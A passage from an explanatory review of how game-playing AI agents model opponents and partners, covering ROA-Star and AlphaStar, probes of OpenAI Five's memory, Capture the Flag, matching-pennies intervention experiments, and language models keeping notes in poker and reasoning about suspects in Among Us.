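where y is the truth about the hidden side, q(h) is the distribution from which the encoder draws h, and N(0, 1) is a standard normal distribution. The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second measures how far q(h) is from the standard normal distribution, which discourages the encoder from storing more than it needs. After this training the encoder stayed fixed, and the agents in the league received its output as an additional input.

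The agents also earned a reward for useful scouting. Every 30 seconds, the system compared the model's error at the start of the period with its lowest error since then, and rewarded the agent for any decrease. Suppose the opponent has a hidden aircraft factory, to which the model gives a probability of 25%. Its error, measured as −log p, is 1.39. A scout then finds evidence that raises the probability to 90% and lowers the error to 0.11, so the agent earns 1.28. The system didn't penalize the agent if the error rose, because an opponent's position becomes harder to predict as the game goes on.

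To isolate the effect of opponent modelling, Huang and colleagues trained their AlphaStar replica for five days with and without it. Both versions then played four opponents that each followed a fixed strategy.

| Opponent's strategy | Replica's win rate | With opponent modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Attack with flying units (Void Rays) | 54% | 60% |
| Invisible soldiers from a building outside the base | 50% | 56% |
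| Attack with Stalkers, a ranged ground unit | 22% | 52% |
| Attack with Disruptors, a ground unit with an explosive attack | 48% | 58% |

The agent with opponent modelling also adapted its play more to its opponent. Both agents preferred the same sequence of technology buildings, but the one with opponent modelling varied even its first technology building depending on the opponent. For example, it built more defensive cannons against invisible soldiers. In 2,000 games between the two agents, it discovered new enemy buildings sooner. These results show an improvement in functional theory of mind in the broad sense, as well as better predictions.

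Huang and colleagues introduced the vector h and the scouting reward together, so it is unclear which was responsible. Scouting more gives an agent more information, so it might have adapted better even without h. Researchers could separate the two by training one agent with the scouting reward but without h as an input, and another with h but without the reward. The opponent model also added information from human games, although the original AlphaStar method also uses human games.

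After ten days of training, the full ROA-Star had an average win rate of 84.1% and won at least 44% of its games against every agent in the two leagues. The replica averaged 70.2% and won only 1% against its most difficult opponent. These figures reflect both the opponent model and the new exploiters, so they are weaker evidence about opponent modelling than the five-day comparison. They also provide little evidence about the original AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained for much longer and on several times as many steps per day.

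### Learning to predict a partner

A developer can also have the agent make additional predictions during training, leaving its structure largely unchanged. In Overcooked, Ruhdorfer tried three of these auxiliary tasks, which were to predict the partner's next action, its next strategic goal, and the activity of its neural network. Predicting the next action is level 2. Predicting the goal is a modest form of level 3, since a goal here may be as simple as using the tomatoes. Predicting network activity is possible only if the partner is a neural network whose activity the developer can record.

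Self-play agents trained with these tasks became better at the game but tended to do worse with other partners. Ruhdorfer suspects that they became overspecialised in playing with themselves. This makes sense, because they learned to predict the behaviour of a copy of themselves. In the kitchen described earlier, a right-hand agent could predict its partner very well by always expecting it to serve the soup. The auxiliary task would reward this expectation, which causes the agent to fail with a partner who doesn't serve.

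The results improved when Ruhdorfer combined the auxiliary tasks with training methods that expose the agent to diverse partners. These agents did better on several benchmarks, especially in that same kitchen, but the benefit was uneven. In tests of how agents handle unusual situations, two of the three best agents in this kitchen had trained with the auxiliary tasks, compared with one of the three best in a second kitchen.

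This makes it harder to defend the view that what agents lack is a dedicated objective for modeling other players. Without varied partners, the objective seems to have strengthened the habits it was supposed to correct. It is more plausible that agents need varied partners first, and that a prediction objective then helps them learn more from the variety. Huang and colleagues' results are compatible with this view, since their agents trained in a league and their opponent model learned from many different human players.

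### Whether a gain shows that something was missing

Supporters of the implicit-model view can accept all of these gains. An agent that plays better after its developers add an opponent model may already have had a weaker model of its own.

The size of the gain from adding a dedicated model does not show whether the original agent already responded to what it scouted. In the earlier air-unit example, an agent won 62% of its games if it ignored scouting and 64.4% if it responded correctly to one sign. If adding a dedicated model raises the win rate to 66%, the gain is 4 percentage points for an agent that ignored scouting and 1.6 points for one that already responded to the sign. Researchers rarely know how often an agent in a complex game would win without any information about its opponent, so they cannot tell which case they are looking at.

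Researchers could test this by hiding what the original agent's scouts had found, instead of giving it more information. If its win rate stayed the same, it probably wasn't using that information. If its win rate fell, it had been using the information in some way, though perhaps only through a simple rule for choosing a response. The researchers would also need to check that the unfamiliar gaps in its input weren't themselves causing the losses.

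The objection is weak against the Defogger experiment because people wrote the bot's rules, so their contents are known. The bot stored where it had last seen enemy units but had no learned forecast of where they would go. The objection is stronger against the ROA-Star comparison, because the replica had an LSTM that could have contained an opponent model. Without the addition, the replica still won about half its games against three of the four specialised opponents. It may have had a partial model of them, or it may have used a robust strategy that worked without recognising them.

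Supporters of the explicit-model view can reply that they expected self-play agents to learn a weak model of other players. Their view requires only that this model is inadequate for unfamiliar players. The remaining disagreement is about how much agents without a dedicated model could improve through more varied training. The implicit-model view would gain support if agents trained with increasingly diverse opponents caught up with agents that also had an opponent model, while a gap that remained, or grew for less familiar opponents, would support the explicit-model view.

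Huang and colleagues also have some more direct evidence about what the original design learns. They recorded the hidden state of their AlphaStar replica in 150 games against each of the four specialised opponents, and plotted it in two dimensions at three times in the game. The points for different opponents were not obviously separated. In the same kind of plot, the vector h from ROA-Star's opponent model formed partly overlapping groups after three minutes and distinct groups after six.

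The replica's memory may still have distinguished between its opponents, even though the plot does not show it. Its hidden state also has to store information about the agent's own army, economy and plans, which could dominate a two-dimensional plot even if some of the numbers reliably encoded the opponent's strategy. The vector h contains only information about the opponent, so clear groups are much easier to obtain. Rabinowitz and colleagues had a similar problem with the ToMnet in a more complex version of their task. Its predictions were good, but they struggled to find any structure in its eight-number description of each agent. When they limited how much information the description could hold, the descriptions separated neatly by type of agent and preferred object. A network can therefore use a distinction that a plot does not show, and a better test would be to train a probe to identify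 the opponent from the replica's hidden state.

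## What has been read from OpenAI Five's memory

Researchers at OpenAI trained probes on OpenAI Five's hidden state, although not to identify its opponents. Raiman and colleagues published the main study in 2019, and Berner and colleagues describe related probes in an appendix to their paper. These are the most direct tests of what either system's memory contains. The hidden state contains information about attacks well before they happen, including attacks by the enemy team. It is much less clear that any of this information concerns what the enemy intends.

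### What the probes predict

Earlier probes of game-playing agents mostly looked for facts about the present. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), for example, tested whether an agent's memory showed who was holding a flag. Raiman and colleagues wanted to find plans, so they trained their probes to predict the future. Each probe, which they call a hidden state decoder, is a small multilayer network that receives the LSTM's hidden state.

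| What the probe predicts | Who reports it | What the outcome depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Which part of the map the hero will reach | Raiman and colleagues | Mainly the agent's own movements |
| Whether the hero will help destroy an enemy building | Both papers | The agent's attack and the enemy's defence |
| Future gold, and rewards and penalties from kills and deaths | Raiman and colleagues | Both teams |
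| The hero's wealth rank within its team | Both papers | The hero and its teammates |
| Which team will win | Both papers | Both teams |
| Whether the enemy team will destroy one of the agent's buildings | Raiman and colleagues | The enemy's attack and the agent's defence |

Only the probe in the last row bears directly on what the enemy is trying to do.

The probes reveal even less about teammates. Each predicts the movements and attacks of the hero whose hidden state it reads. Neither paper reports using one hero's hidden state to predict where a teammate will go or what it will attack, though this would be a simple test of whether the five copies anticipate one another.

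### How labels reach beyond a training slice

To train a probe, researchers need to know the right answer for each moment. An attack 60 seconds away falls outside the 34-second slices on which OpenAI Five trained. Raiman and colleagues considered using saved games, in which the whole future is known. They worried that probes trained this way might generalise poorly or miss how the agent reconsiders its plans, and the method did not fit OpenAI's continuous training. They therefore computed labels backwards from events, using the rule

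y_t = max(γ · y_{t+1}, x_t), with γ = 1 − 1/900.

Here x_t is 1 if the event happens at step t and 0 otherwise. The label y_t is 1 when the event happens and is multiplied by γ for each step before that. At 7.5 steps a second, the label 60 seconds before the event is γ⁴⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61. It is about 0.78 at 30 seconds, 0.47 at 90 seconds and 0.08 at five minutes.

If the event happens after the slice ends, the probe's prediction at the end of the slice replaces the missing label. Suppose a tower falls 450 steps after a slice begins. When the slice ends after 256 steps, the fall is still 194 steps away, so an accurate probe would output γ¹⁹⁴ ≈ 0.81. Discounting this over the 256 steps back to the start gives 0.81 × 0.75 ≈ 0.61, the same label as before. As with the value function, the probe has to learn from slices that contain the event before it can supply useful labels for earlier ones.

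The rule for rewards adds values instead of taking their maximum (y_t = γ · y_{t+1} + x_t), so two upcoming kills produce a larger label than one. The winner prediction is not discounted, because it concerns the final result, not how soon something will happen.

The discount makes a single output ambiguous. An output of 0.39 could mean a 50% chance of an attack 30 seconds away, or a 100% chance of one almost two minutes away. Berner and colleagues warn that, because of the discount, their building predictions are not calibrated probabilities.

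### What the self-play games showed

Raiman and colleagues tested the building predictions on 1,000 self-play games. They converted each output into a yes-or-no prediction, using a threshold chosen on 4,000 other games. They measured recall, which is the share of real events that the probe predicted, and F1.

Predictions of the team's own objectives (the buildings it would destroy) reached their best scores by about version 10,000 of the agent. Predictions of the enemy's objectives kept improving until the last version, 56,000. As the agent trained longer, the probes also made correct predictions earlier.

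These version numbers almost certainly belong to Rerun, an agent that OpenAI trained from scratch after the match against OG. The agent that beat OG had gone through more than 220,000 versions. The difference matters little for the result, since Rerun used the same design and eventually won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. On Berner and colleagues' rating scale, where a gap of 8.3 points corresponds to a win rate of about 80%, Rerun was rated 210 at version 15,000, and the agent that beat OG was rated 254. So the probes could predict the team's own attacks about as well as they ever would while the agent was still much weaker than it later became, but their predictions of enemy attacks improved as the agent did.

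This pattern fits the implicit-model view, since a stronger agent should anticipate its enemies better. But in self-play the enemy changes too. Later versions may attack in a more orderly way, which would make their attacks easier to predict even if the defending network had learned nothing new about them. The probes may also have improved, because OpenAI trained them alongside the agent. Researchers could separate these effects by running every version of the network on the same recorded games and training a new probe for each version on the same amount of data. The paper doesn't specify whether all versions were tested on the same games.

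Raiman and colleagues conclude that OpenAI Five plans 30 to 90 seconds ahead, though they write "minutes" in their abstract. They base this partly on the earliest moment at which a probe correctly predicted each event, which depends on the threshold for counting a prediction. With a threshold of 0.5, even a probe that matched its labels perfectly could not predict an attack more than 83 seconds ahead, because the label for any later attack is below 0.5. A fluctuating output could also cross the threshold by chance and count as an early success if the attack eventually came. Separate accuracy figures for 30, 60 and 90 seconds before an event, including false alarms, would be more informative. The range of 30 to 90 seconds is therefore only a rough estimate of how far ahead the hidden state carries useful information.

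### The games against OG

In the first of the two games against OG, the probes predicted that OpenAI Five would attack the towers in the middle of the map. OpenAI Five was about to destroy those towers 55 seconds later, and by then the predictions included towers inside OG's base. It attacked those after another 29 seconds.

In the second game, the probes predicted that OpenAI Five would attack a tower at the top of the map. The team reached it 27 seconds later, and the probes then also predicted an attack on a tower on the left side of OG's base. After another 36 seconds, an OG hero came to defend that tower, and the probes stopped predicting that the attack would continue.

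Berner and colleagues describe two similar reversals in the first game. OpenAI Five's Gyrocopter and Crystal Maiden attacked a tower on the bottom lane, and the predictions that they would help destroy it rose. OG's heroes chased them away, and the predictions fell to zero. OpenAI Five's creeps destroyed the tower half a minute later anyway. Later, all five of OpenAI Five's heroes attacked a tower in the middle lane. Several OG heroes arrived to defend it just before it fell. Most of OpenAI Five's heroes chased them some distance, and the predictions for those heroes dropped.

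The bottom-lane case shows that the probe's predictions depended on the heroes' part in the attack and not just on the condition of the tower, which was about to fall. The case is less informative about whether the hidden state contained a forecast of OG's defence, because the predictions collapsed when the defenders arrived, and by then anyone watching could see that the attack was in trouble. With such a forecast, the predictions might have started to fall while the defenders were still out of sight, but the forecast could also have been present and too uncertain to lower the output much. To find out, researchers would need to collect every attack on a tower and check whether the predictions fell before defenders became visible, and whether they did so more often when defenders were really on their way.

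Neither paper scores the building predictions over the whole match. The two games lasted about 38 and 21 minutes, and the researchers chose the published examples because the predictions changed in an interesting way at those moments. Raiman and colleagues call their analysis of these games qualitative and acknowledge that the predictions were sometimes wrong, partly because the enemy was unpredictable. All the building examples concern OpenAI Five's own attacks. Neither paper gives an example of the enemy-objective probe predicting an attack by OG, so the evidence for that probe comes entirely from self-play.

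### Win predictions and the choice of heroes

OpenAI added the win prediction in late June 2018 to see how the network evaluated a game. At a public event that August, OpenAI Five played three games against a team of strong players, including four former professionals. According to OpenAI (2018), the network predicted a 95% chance of winning the first game and 76.2% for the second, and it won both. For the third, the audience deliberately chose a bad set of heroes for it. Its estimated chance of winning was 2.9% before the start and rose to 17% at one point, but it lost. Three games are too few to check whether the percentages were accurate, but the first forecast was informative because human observers had thought the teams were about evenly matched.

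OpenAI also used this output to choose heroes. In the draft before a normal game of Dota 2, the two teams take turns picking heroes. OpenAI gave the network an artificial first frame for every possible pair of teams and recorded each win prediction, instead of training an agent to draft. With the 17 heroes available against OG, there were 4,900,896 such pairs. A search program then picked the hero that would leave OpenAI Five with the best prediction if the opponent answered with the strongest possible picks.

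In the draft for the first game against OG, the prediction rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first pick, and OG's next two picks raised it further. OG's last two picks left it unchanged, which means that they were the best available by the program's estimate. One of them was Riki, a hero that people play very differently from the way OpenAI Five does.

The tool modelled every opponent as a copy of OpenAI Five, much like the tree-search planner in Goodman and Lucas's war game. The network had learned its win predictions in self-play, so the percentage after OG picked Riki was an estimate of how well a copy of OpenAI Five would do with Riki. The artificial frame contained no information about OG's players. The network also gave a low value to Earthshaker, a hero whose main ability OpenAI Five had trouble dealing with, so the tool would probably underestimate a human team that used this hero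 well. The tool was still useful, at least for an agent that was already so strong.

The win prediction also changed during play. In the first game against OG, it dropped after about five minutes, when OG killed three of OpenAI Five's heroes in close succession. It rose to 95% after about 18 minutes, when OpenAI Five killed three of OG's heroes and gathered in the middle lane. When OpenAI later replayed this game through successive versions of Rerun, their predictions gradually came to resemble those of the agent that had played. Rerun made no decisions in the game, so the win prediction seems to rest largely on facts about the game state that another network can detect, rather than on plans specific to the agent that was playing.

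Unlike the other predictions that Berner and colleagues describe, the win prediction sent a small training signal into the LSTM, which may have put some of the information about the winner in the hidden state. The effect is probably small, because the value function already needs much the same information. OpenAI could have measured it by training an otherwise identical agent with this signal blocked and comparing how well the winner could be predicted from each agent's hidden state.

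A probe can also fail when nothing is wrong with the network. The pseudonymous writer gwern, in a discussion of OpenAI Five's losing matches in August 2018, quotes OpenAI's Greg Brockman as saying that the win prediction had become unreliable, probably because OpenAI had stopped training it. If so, the agent's hidden state had kept changing while the win prediction was still fitted to an earlier version. A probe's poor result is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing, unless researchers have trained the probe on the current version of the agent.

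### Plans and visible facts

When a probe predicts an attack, the hidden state could contain the attacking team's plan or just facts from which any good observer would expect the attack. For example, if five heroes are walking along a lane towards a damaged, undefended tower, a spectator would predict that the tower will soon fall. A probe could make the same prediction from the heroes' positions and the tower's health, even if the network had no plan and made each decision only a moment in advance.

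Neither paper reports the most obvious check, which is to train the same kind of probe on the agent's raw observations. Suppose the probe on the hidden state had an F1 score of 0.70. If a probe on the current observation scored 0.68, nearly everything the first probe needed would be visible at that moment, and the hidden-state result would be weak evidence of planning. If the second probe scored only 0.40, the network must have gathered information over time or processed it into a more useful form.

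*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play* (2026) includes such a comparison for a language model that plays simple games. A predictor trained on the observable history of the game did almost as well as a probe of the model's internal activity at predicting the opponent's strategy. The predictor did no better than chance at predicting the opponent's type, while the probe did well. The observable history could therefore explain most of the probe's success with strategy, but the comparison gives no reason to think it explains the success with type.

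When OpenAI Five's hidden state is compared with its observations, the result depends on which observations are used. Everything in the hidden state comes from what the network has received since the start of the game, so a large enough predictor given the entire history could in principle reproduce any result. A comparison with the current frame would show how much the LSTM contributes by remembering, and a comparison with a small predictor given the recent history would show how much it contributes by processing what it remembers.

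The probes' multiple layers add to the uncertainty because they can do some of the processing themselves. OpenAI Five's policy and value outputs read the hidden state through linear layers, which only take weighted sums. If a linear probe could predict an enemy attack equally well, the policy output could use that information immediately. If only a larger probe could, the policy output might not be able to use the prediction at that step, although the LSTM could still process the information further at later steps.

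Another possible check is to probe an untrained LSTM, since Mikulik and colleagues found that even random networks can retain enough of the past for a powerful probe to recover useful estimates. Raiman and colleagues' scores rose during training, which gives some reassurance that the later hidden states contain more than a random network would retain by accident.

### Enemy intentions and danger

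Another problem with the enemy-objective probe is that its label records what happened, not what the enemy intended. The label records no event if the enemy plans to destroy a tower but the agent's team drives the enemy away, and it does record one if the enemy comes for a kill and destroys the tower only because the defenders are dead. The probe therefore learns to predict successful attacks, which depend on the defence as well as on the enemy's intention.

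OpenAI Five also has a simpler reason to store information about such attacks. Because the enemy's rewards count against the agent's team, each of its heroes loses 3 points when a second-line tower falls, before an adjustment that reduces most rewards as the game goes on. A hero's death takes 1 point from that hero, and a win is worth 5. The value function can't estimate future reward accurately without information about which towers are in danger. The hidden state could therefore contain everything the probe needs without separately representing the enemy's goal.

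When the enemy feints, a position can look dangerous even though no attack is intended. Suppose the Red team gathers near a Blue tower to draw Blue's heroes there, but plans to leave and kill Roshan. A network that only estimates danger would predict that the tower will fall, because teams in that position usually attack, while one that has recognised the plan would predict that Red will leave. The two networks would make the same prediction on ordinary attacks, which are presumably far more common, so an average over 1,000 games may hardly distinguish them.

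Researchers can test this in self-play because they can also read the enemy's memory. They could use the probe for Red's own objectives to estimate which tower Red plans to attack, then train a probe on Blue's hidden state to predict that plan, including attacks that Red later abandons. If Blue's hidden state predicted Red's plans better than Blue's observations did, even when the tower was in equal danger, this would be much better evidence of level 3 modelling. Researchers would first have to establish that the plan estimated by Red's probe reflected something Red was pursuing.

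### Predicting a copy

In the 1,000 test games, essentially the same network evaluated positions and chose actions for both sides. If it would attack an undefended tower as Blue, it could predict that Red would do the same, and in self-play this prediction would usually be correct. The network processes the abilities and items of allied and enemy heroes with the same weights, which may make it easier to use its own choices to predict the opponent's.

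Predicting another player's behavior from one's own is still a way of modeling that player. If the network worked this way, that would support a limited form of the implicit-model view. But supporters of the explicit-model view could say that the network's hidden state contains only knowledge about copies of itself.

Researchers could test this on the 4,117 public games that human teams played to the end. They could first apply the enemy-objective probe from self-play without retraining it. If it predicted human attacks as well as attacks by copies of OpenAI Five, the information would not be specific to self-play. If it did worse, they could train a second probe on the hidden states from some of the human games and test it on the rest. If the second probe succeeded, the network would encode information about human attacks, but in a different form. If both probes failed, the hidden state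 would probably lack this information, provided there were enough attacks to learn from.

Games between Rerun and the original OpenAI Five would be a useful intermediate test. The two agents had the same design but were trained separately, so neither was playing a copy of itself. If predictions were less accurate in these games than in self-play, that would suggest the network had learned the habits of its own version. A further drop in accuracy against people would show how much harder human behaviour is for it to predict.

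### Whether the agent acts on the predictions

Showing whether the policy uses these predictions would require an intervention, and Raiman and colleagues do not report one. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses such an experiment on a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. When researchers changed the network's internal activity so that a probe decoded a different board, the predicted moves also changed to suit that board.

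A corresponding test for OpenAI Five would start at a moment when the enemy-objective probe predicts an attack on a tower in the top lane. Researchers would change the hidden state so that the probe predicted an attack on the bottom lane instead, without changing the observations. If the agent's heroes then moved towards the bottom lane more often, and an equally large change in a random direction did not have the same effect, the policy would be using the information. To test for intentions, the change would also have to leave the estimated danger to each tower the same, since heroes might otherwise defend a tower only because it seemed likely to fall.

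### Whether anything comparable exists for AlphaStar

No comparable probe study of DeepMind's AlphaStar seems to have been published. The experiments by Vinyals and colleagues described earlier compare win rates and ratings, which do not show what the hidden state contains. The closest counterpart is DeepMind's visualisation of one game against the professional player MaNa, which displays the network's observations, its internal activity, some of its candidate actions and its predicted outcome. The visualisation does not test whether the internal activity contains information about MaNa's plans.

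*Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (2023) interprets AlphaStar's decisions from its play, not its hidden state. In one example, AlphaStar fails to build defences against Oracles, enemy flying units that then devastate its base. The paper attributes this to a failure to recognise the threat. AlphaStar might also have recognised it and responded poorly, or prepared for something that seemed more likely. A probe could help distinguish these explanations by showing whether the hidden state contained any sign of the Oracles before they arrived.

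AlphaStar would in some ways be a better subject than OpenAI Five. Its league opponents followed many different strategies, and an opponent of another race always used a different network, so a probe could not succeed simply by predicting a copy of the agent. DeepMind's training system also specified which strategy some of these opponents were meant to follow, so researchers could label the opponents' plans as well as their eventual attacks. They could train a probe on games against some league members and test it on others whose strategies look the same at first but later diverge. They would again need to compare the probe with a predictor that uses only AlphaStar's observations, and the most informative moments would be those before the opponents' visible units and buildings revealed their strategies.

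## Tests on other game-playing agents

The published probes of OpenAI Five do not include a comparison with an untrained network, and OpenAI's researchers did not report changing OpenAI Five's memory to see whether its play would change accordingly. Researchers have run both kinds of test on other agents in simpler games.

### Capture the Flag

DeepMind trained agents to play Capture the Flag, a mode of the first-person shooter Quake III Arena. A player scores by carrying the enemy flag back to base while the team's own flag is safe there. Tagging an opponent sends it back to its base and makes it drop any flag it is carrying. Each agent receives only the image on its own screen and cannot communicate with its teammate outside the game.

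The agents trained in a population of 30. Each training game used four different members of similar strength, so, unlike OpenAI Five, an agent never had itself as a teammate. Teammates could still have similar networks, because members that fell behind copied the networks of better ones.

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* describes how researchers probed these agents. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game and asked each one about five moments, from 20 frames earlier to 20 frames later. This gave 200 features, such as whether the agent had recently seen its teammate and whether it would soon be in the opponent's base. The probes were linear, so they did much less processing of their own than the multilayer probes on OpenAI Five. The researchers also probed an untrained network and the same agent at several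 stages of training, and found that the probes could recover more information as the agent learned.

Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random moment when the feature is true above a random moment when it is false, so guessing scores 50%. For the stronger agent, the probe for whether both flags were lying away from their bases scored 91%, compared with 70% for an agent trained by self-play. Training with more varied partners may have contributed to this difference, but the stronger agent also had a more elaborate memory and learned its own intermediate rewards.

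Some individual neurons tracked a single feature of the game. One was active only when the agent's teammate was holding the flag, and another tracked whether an opponent had taken the agent's flag. After 45,000 training games, this kind of information was spread over many neurons, but by about 200,000 games a single neuron carried it. The agents learned about flags before they learned about tagging or their teammate's situation, probably because flags matter more directly for winning.

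Nearly all of this is level 1. It may not require much inference, since the game displays the status of the flags on every player's screen. The parts of the image that most affected the neuron for an enemy flag carrier included the carrier itself and, once the flag was back, the on-screen information. The comparison did not include a probe on the image, which would have shown how much the memory added. The questions about the future are also easy. At 15 observations a second, 20 frames is at most 1.3 seconds, and the answer over such a short time can mostly be predicted from a player's current movement. The probes on OpenAI Five predicted events much further ahead.

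The researchers also tested the agents with forty people, who played in randomly mixed teams without knowing which of the other players were agents. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) reports that participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players in a survey afterwards, but it gives no scores. Because the participants did not know which players were agents, a prejudice for or against machines cannot explain the result. But the agents were also much better players. A team of two people captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than a team of two agents, and people may well describe a teammate who wins them games as collaborative. The rating therefore shows that the agents made good partners for strangers, but it does not show that they worked out what those partners wanted.

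Some evidence suggests that the agents learned little about the particular players they faced. Two professional game testers played repeatedly against the same pair of agents on one fixed map. After six hours, the testers were winning consistently because they had drawn maps of the agents' preferred routes and stayed off them. When the map changed each time, they won only 25% of games. An agent that noticed its opponents avoiding its usual routes might have changed routes, but it had only one five-minute game in which to notice.

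### Recognising an opponent

Matching pennies is a better test of whether an agent tells its opponents apart. Two players each choose one of two pennies. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. As in rock-paper-scissors, a player can exploit an opponent that follows a pattern.

In *Representational Geometry of Social Inference and Generalization in a Competitive Game*, Ostrow, Yang and Seo trained a 128-unit LSTM on this game by reinforcement learning. It played against 310 different programs of three kinds, with a new opponent every 150 rounds. Its only inputs were its last choice and whether that choice had won, so it had no direct information about which program it was facing.

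| Kind of opponent | How it chooses | Best result available |
|---|---|---|
| Bias detector | Looks for habits in the agent's recent choices and exploits them | Win half the rounds by choosing at random |
| Weighted history | Responds to recent choices and outcomes, with some randomness | Win more than half |
| Fixed pattern | Repeats a sequence of up to six choices | Win every round |

A linear probe on the agent's hidden state identified which of three kinds of opponent the agent was facing with 95% accuracy after 20 rounds and 100% after 50. Guessing would be right about a third of the time. The agent then played 450 rounds against other opponents before facing the original three kinds again, and the same probe still worked, so the network had stored the opponent's kind in a stable form.

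The probe might still have been detecting something simpler, such as a trace of the last few moves. Ostrow and colleagues reduced this problem when they compared the network's memory of different opponents. After the network had played 50 rounds against an opponent, they fed it each of the 64 possible three-round sequences of choices and results, and averaged the resulting hidden states. The 64 sequences were the same for every opponent, so differences between the averages had to come from earlier rounds. The averages for many kinds of opponent still formed separate groups.

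In *Neural Representations of Opponent Strategy Support the Adaptive Behavior of Recurrent Actor-Critics*, a conference abstract on the same project, Ostrow (2022) adds that the network's ability to adapt and its representation of the opponent emerged together over training. We would expect this if one depended on the other, but both might simply improve with practice.

### Changing the memory

The matching-pennies network may not have used the information that the probe found. It can win almost every round against a fixed pattern but only about half against a bias detector. If it kept a running tally of its wins, a probe could distinguish these two opponents from the tally, even if the tally had no effect on whether the network chose heads or tails.

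Ostrow and colleagues therefore carried out an intervention, in which they replaced the hidden state s with

s′ = s + Wᵀ(ĉ − Ws).

Each row of W is a direction that the probe uses to recognise opponents, Ws is the position of the hidden state along those directions, and ĉ is a position typical of another opponent. The rows are perpendicular and have length 1, so Ws′ = ĉ. The probe now identifies the other opponent, and the rest of the hidden state is unchanged.

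For example, a network with two neurons and one direction might have the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the hidden state (1, 2). The state's position along the direction is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. If the other opponent's usual position is −1, the state has to move by −3.2 along the direction, to (−0.92, −0.56). Its position at right angles to the direction, along (0.8, −0.6), stays at −0.4.

Ostrow and colleagues chose directions that did not immediately affect the policy's output, so the change could affect play only through the network's further processing. This rules out that they had just pushed the output towards one of the pennies. After the change, the agent's reward fell to the level of random play.

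This experiment is better evidence than any published probe of OpenAI Five that an agent trained only on reward can store and use information about its opponent. But it has two gaps. Ostrow and colleagues do not report the effect of an equally large change in a random direction, so the agent may have lost reward because the network could not function in the new hidden state. They also measured how much reward the agent lost, not whether it started to play the right reply to the substituted opponent. If the new hidden state matched a program that repeats "heads, heads, tails", the agent should start to play the winning reply to that sequence, which a scrambled network would be very unlikely to do.

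*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same combination of probes and interventions to study planning in agents that solve Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. For example, if an agent's memory seems to contain a route round the left side of a wall, researchers can write in a route round the right side and see which way the agent goes. The paper also examines whether representations of plans emerge during training at the same time as behaviour that looks like planning. Sokoban has no second player, so this work concerns an agent's own plans rather than what it learns about other players.

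### Opponents the network had never met

Ostrow and colleagues also tested the matching-pennies network on 193 programs of five kinds that it had not trained against. Some of these programs learned during the game, and others copied the network's choices from a few rounds earlier. The network did about as well against each kind as networks of the same design that had trained only against that kind.

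In 129 of the 193 cases, the hidden state was very close to one that the network had reached with a training opponent, so it could reuse a reply it had already learned. In 42 cases, the state was not close to any reached with a training opponent, or to the nearest equivalent among the weighted-history programs. These counts depend on a cut-off that Ostrow and colleagues set by hand, but they suggest that the network responded to most new opponents as if they were ones it had trained with.

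This weakens the explicit-model view, at least for simple games. Training against varied opponents was enough for the network to adapt to new ones, even though it had no component or training objective for modelling others. Its training was much better suited to this than OpenAI Five's, because it played against hundreds of distinct strategies and recognising them was almost the only way to win more than half its games. The new opponents were also still short programs that choose between two pennies, so they differed far less from its training opponents than people did from OpenAI Five's.

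The information is at level 2, because the programs had no goals or beliefs for the network to represent. Ostrow and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that came closer to level 3, in Matiisen and colleagues' *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018). The hidden layers of an agent in a cooperative game learned to represent its partner's intention, but the agent could not cope with new partners. The agent's network had no memory, so it could not have learned about a partner over time.

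Stepanik (2023), in *LSTM model predicting outcome of strategic thinking task exhibits representations of level-k*, found something that resembles level 4. He trained a recurrent network on rock-paper-scissors and could extract from its hidden activity what economists call the level k of a player's reasoning. If a player with k = 0 throws rock, a player with k = 1 expects rock and throws paper, a player with k = 2 expects paper and throws scissors, and so on. But each extra step of reasoning moves the throw one place along the repeating cycle of rock, paper, scissors, so a network could encode k as a regularity in what players throw, which is level 2, without representing what anyone expects.

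### Poker players that keep notes

Language models can play games through text, and researchers can read their opinions of other players or ask for them. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) ran 20 sessions in which three copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 played 100 hands of poker against one another. In half of the sessions, each agent could keep a file of notes between hands. The agents also received strategic advice in half of the sessions with notes and half of those without. Claude Sonnet 4 then graded the notes from 0 to 5, and a model from another company graded a sample of them very similarly.

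| Grade | What the notes contain | Level of modelling as defined earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about a particular opponent | None |
| 1 | Frequencies, such as how often a player folds | 2 |
| 2 | Labels such as "aggressive player" | 2 |
| 3 | Conditional predictions, such as what a check after a bet implies | 1 or 2 |
| 4 | A plan that relies on a prediction | 2, applied to the agent's own choices |
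| 5 | What the opponent thinks about the agent | 4 |

With notes, the highest grade in a session averaged 3.0 for agents with advice and 2.8 for those without it. Lin and Hou also write that individual agents often reached 5, which is hard to reconcile with these averages. Without notes, the grade was 0 in all ten sessions. Lin and Hou conclude that lasting memory is necessary and sufficient for this kind of opponent modelling.

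This result was almost unavoidable, because the graders looked only at notes and Lin and Hou had forbidden the agents without memory to write any. Those agents still received information about the game in their prompts and could have reasoned about their opponents without writing anything for the graders to read. Lin and Hou acknowledge that the two groups had different instructions, and suggest adding agents that reflect on their opponents but cannot save their conclusions. The claim that nobody prompted the modelling is also doubtful, since the instructions for agents without advice included tracking opponents.

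The notes were not very accurate. Lin and Hou checked 56 labels against how the players actually differed from the rest of the table, and 55.4% had the direction of the difference right, which is not clearly better than chance. Stronger labels tended to go to players who differed more. All the players were copies of one model, so there may have been little difference to notice.

### Suspicion and deception in Among Us

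Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, asked language models playing Among Us for their beliefs about the other players. Most players are crewmates, who have tasks to finish, and one or two are impostors, who secretly kill crewmates. When someone finds a body, the players meet to discuss it and may vote to eject a suspect. Before and after each discussion, every agent stated how likely each other player was to be an impostor. The benchmark covers 21 models and 8,718 games.

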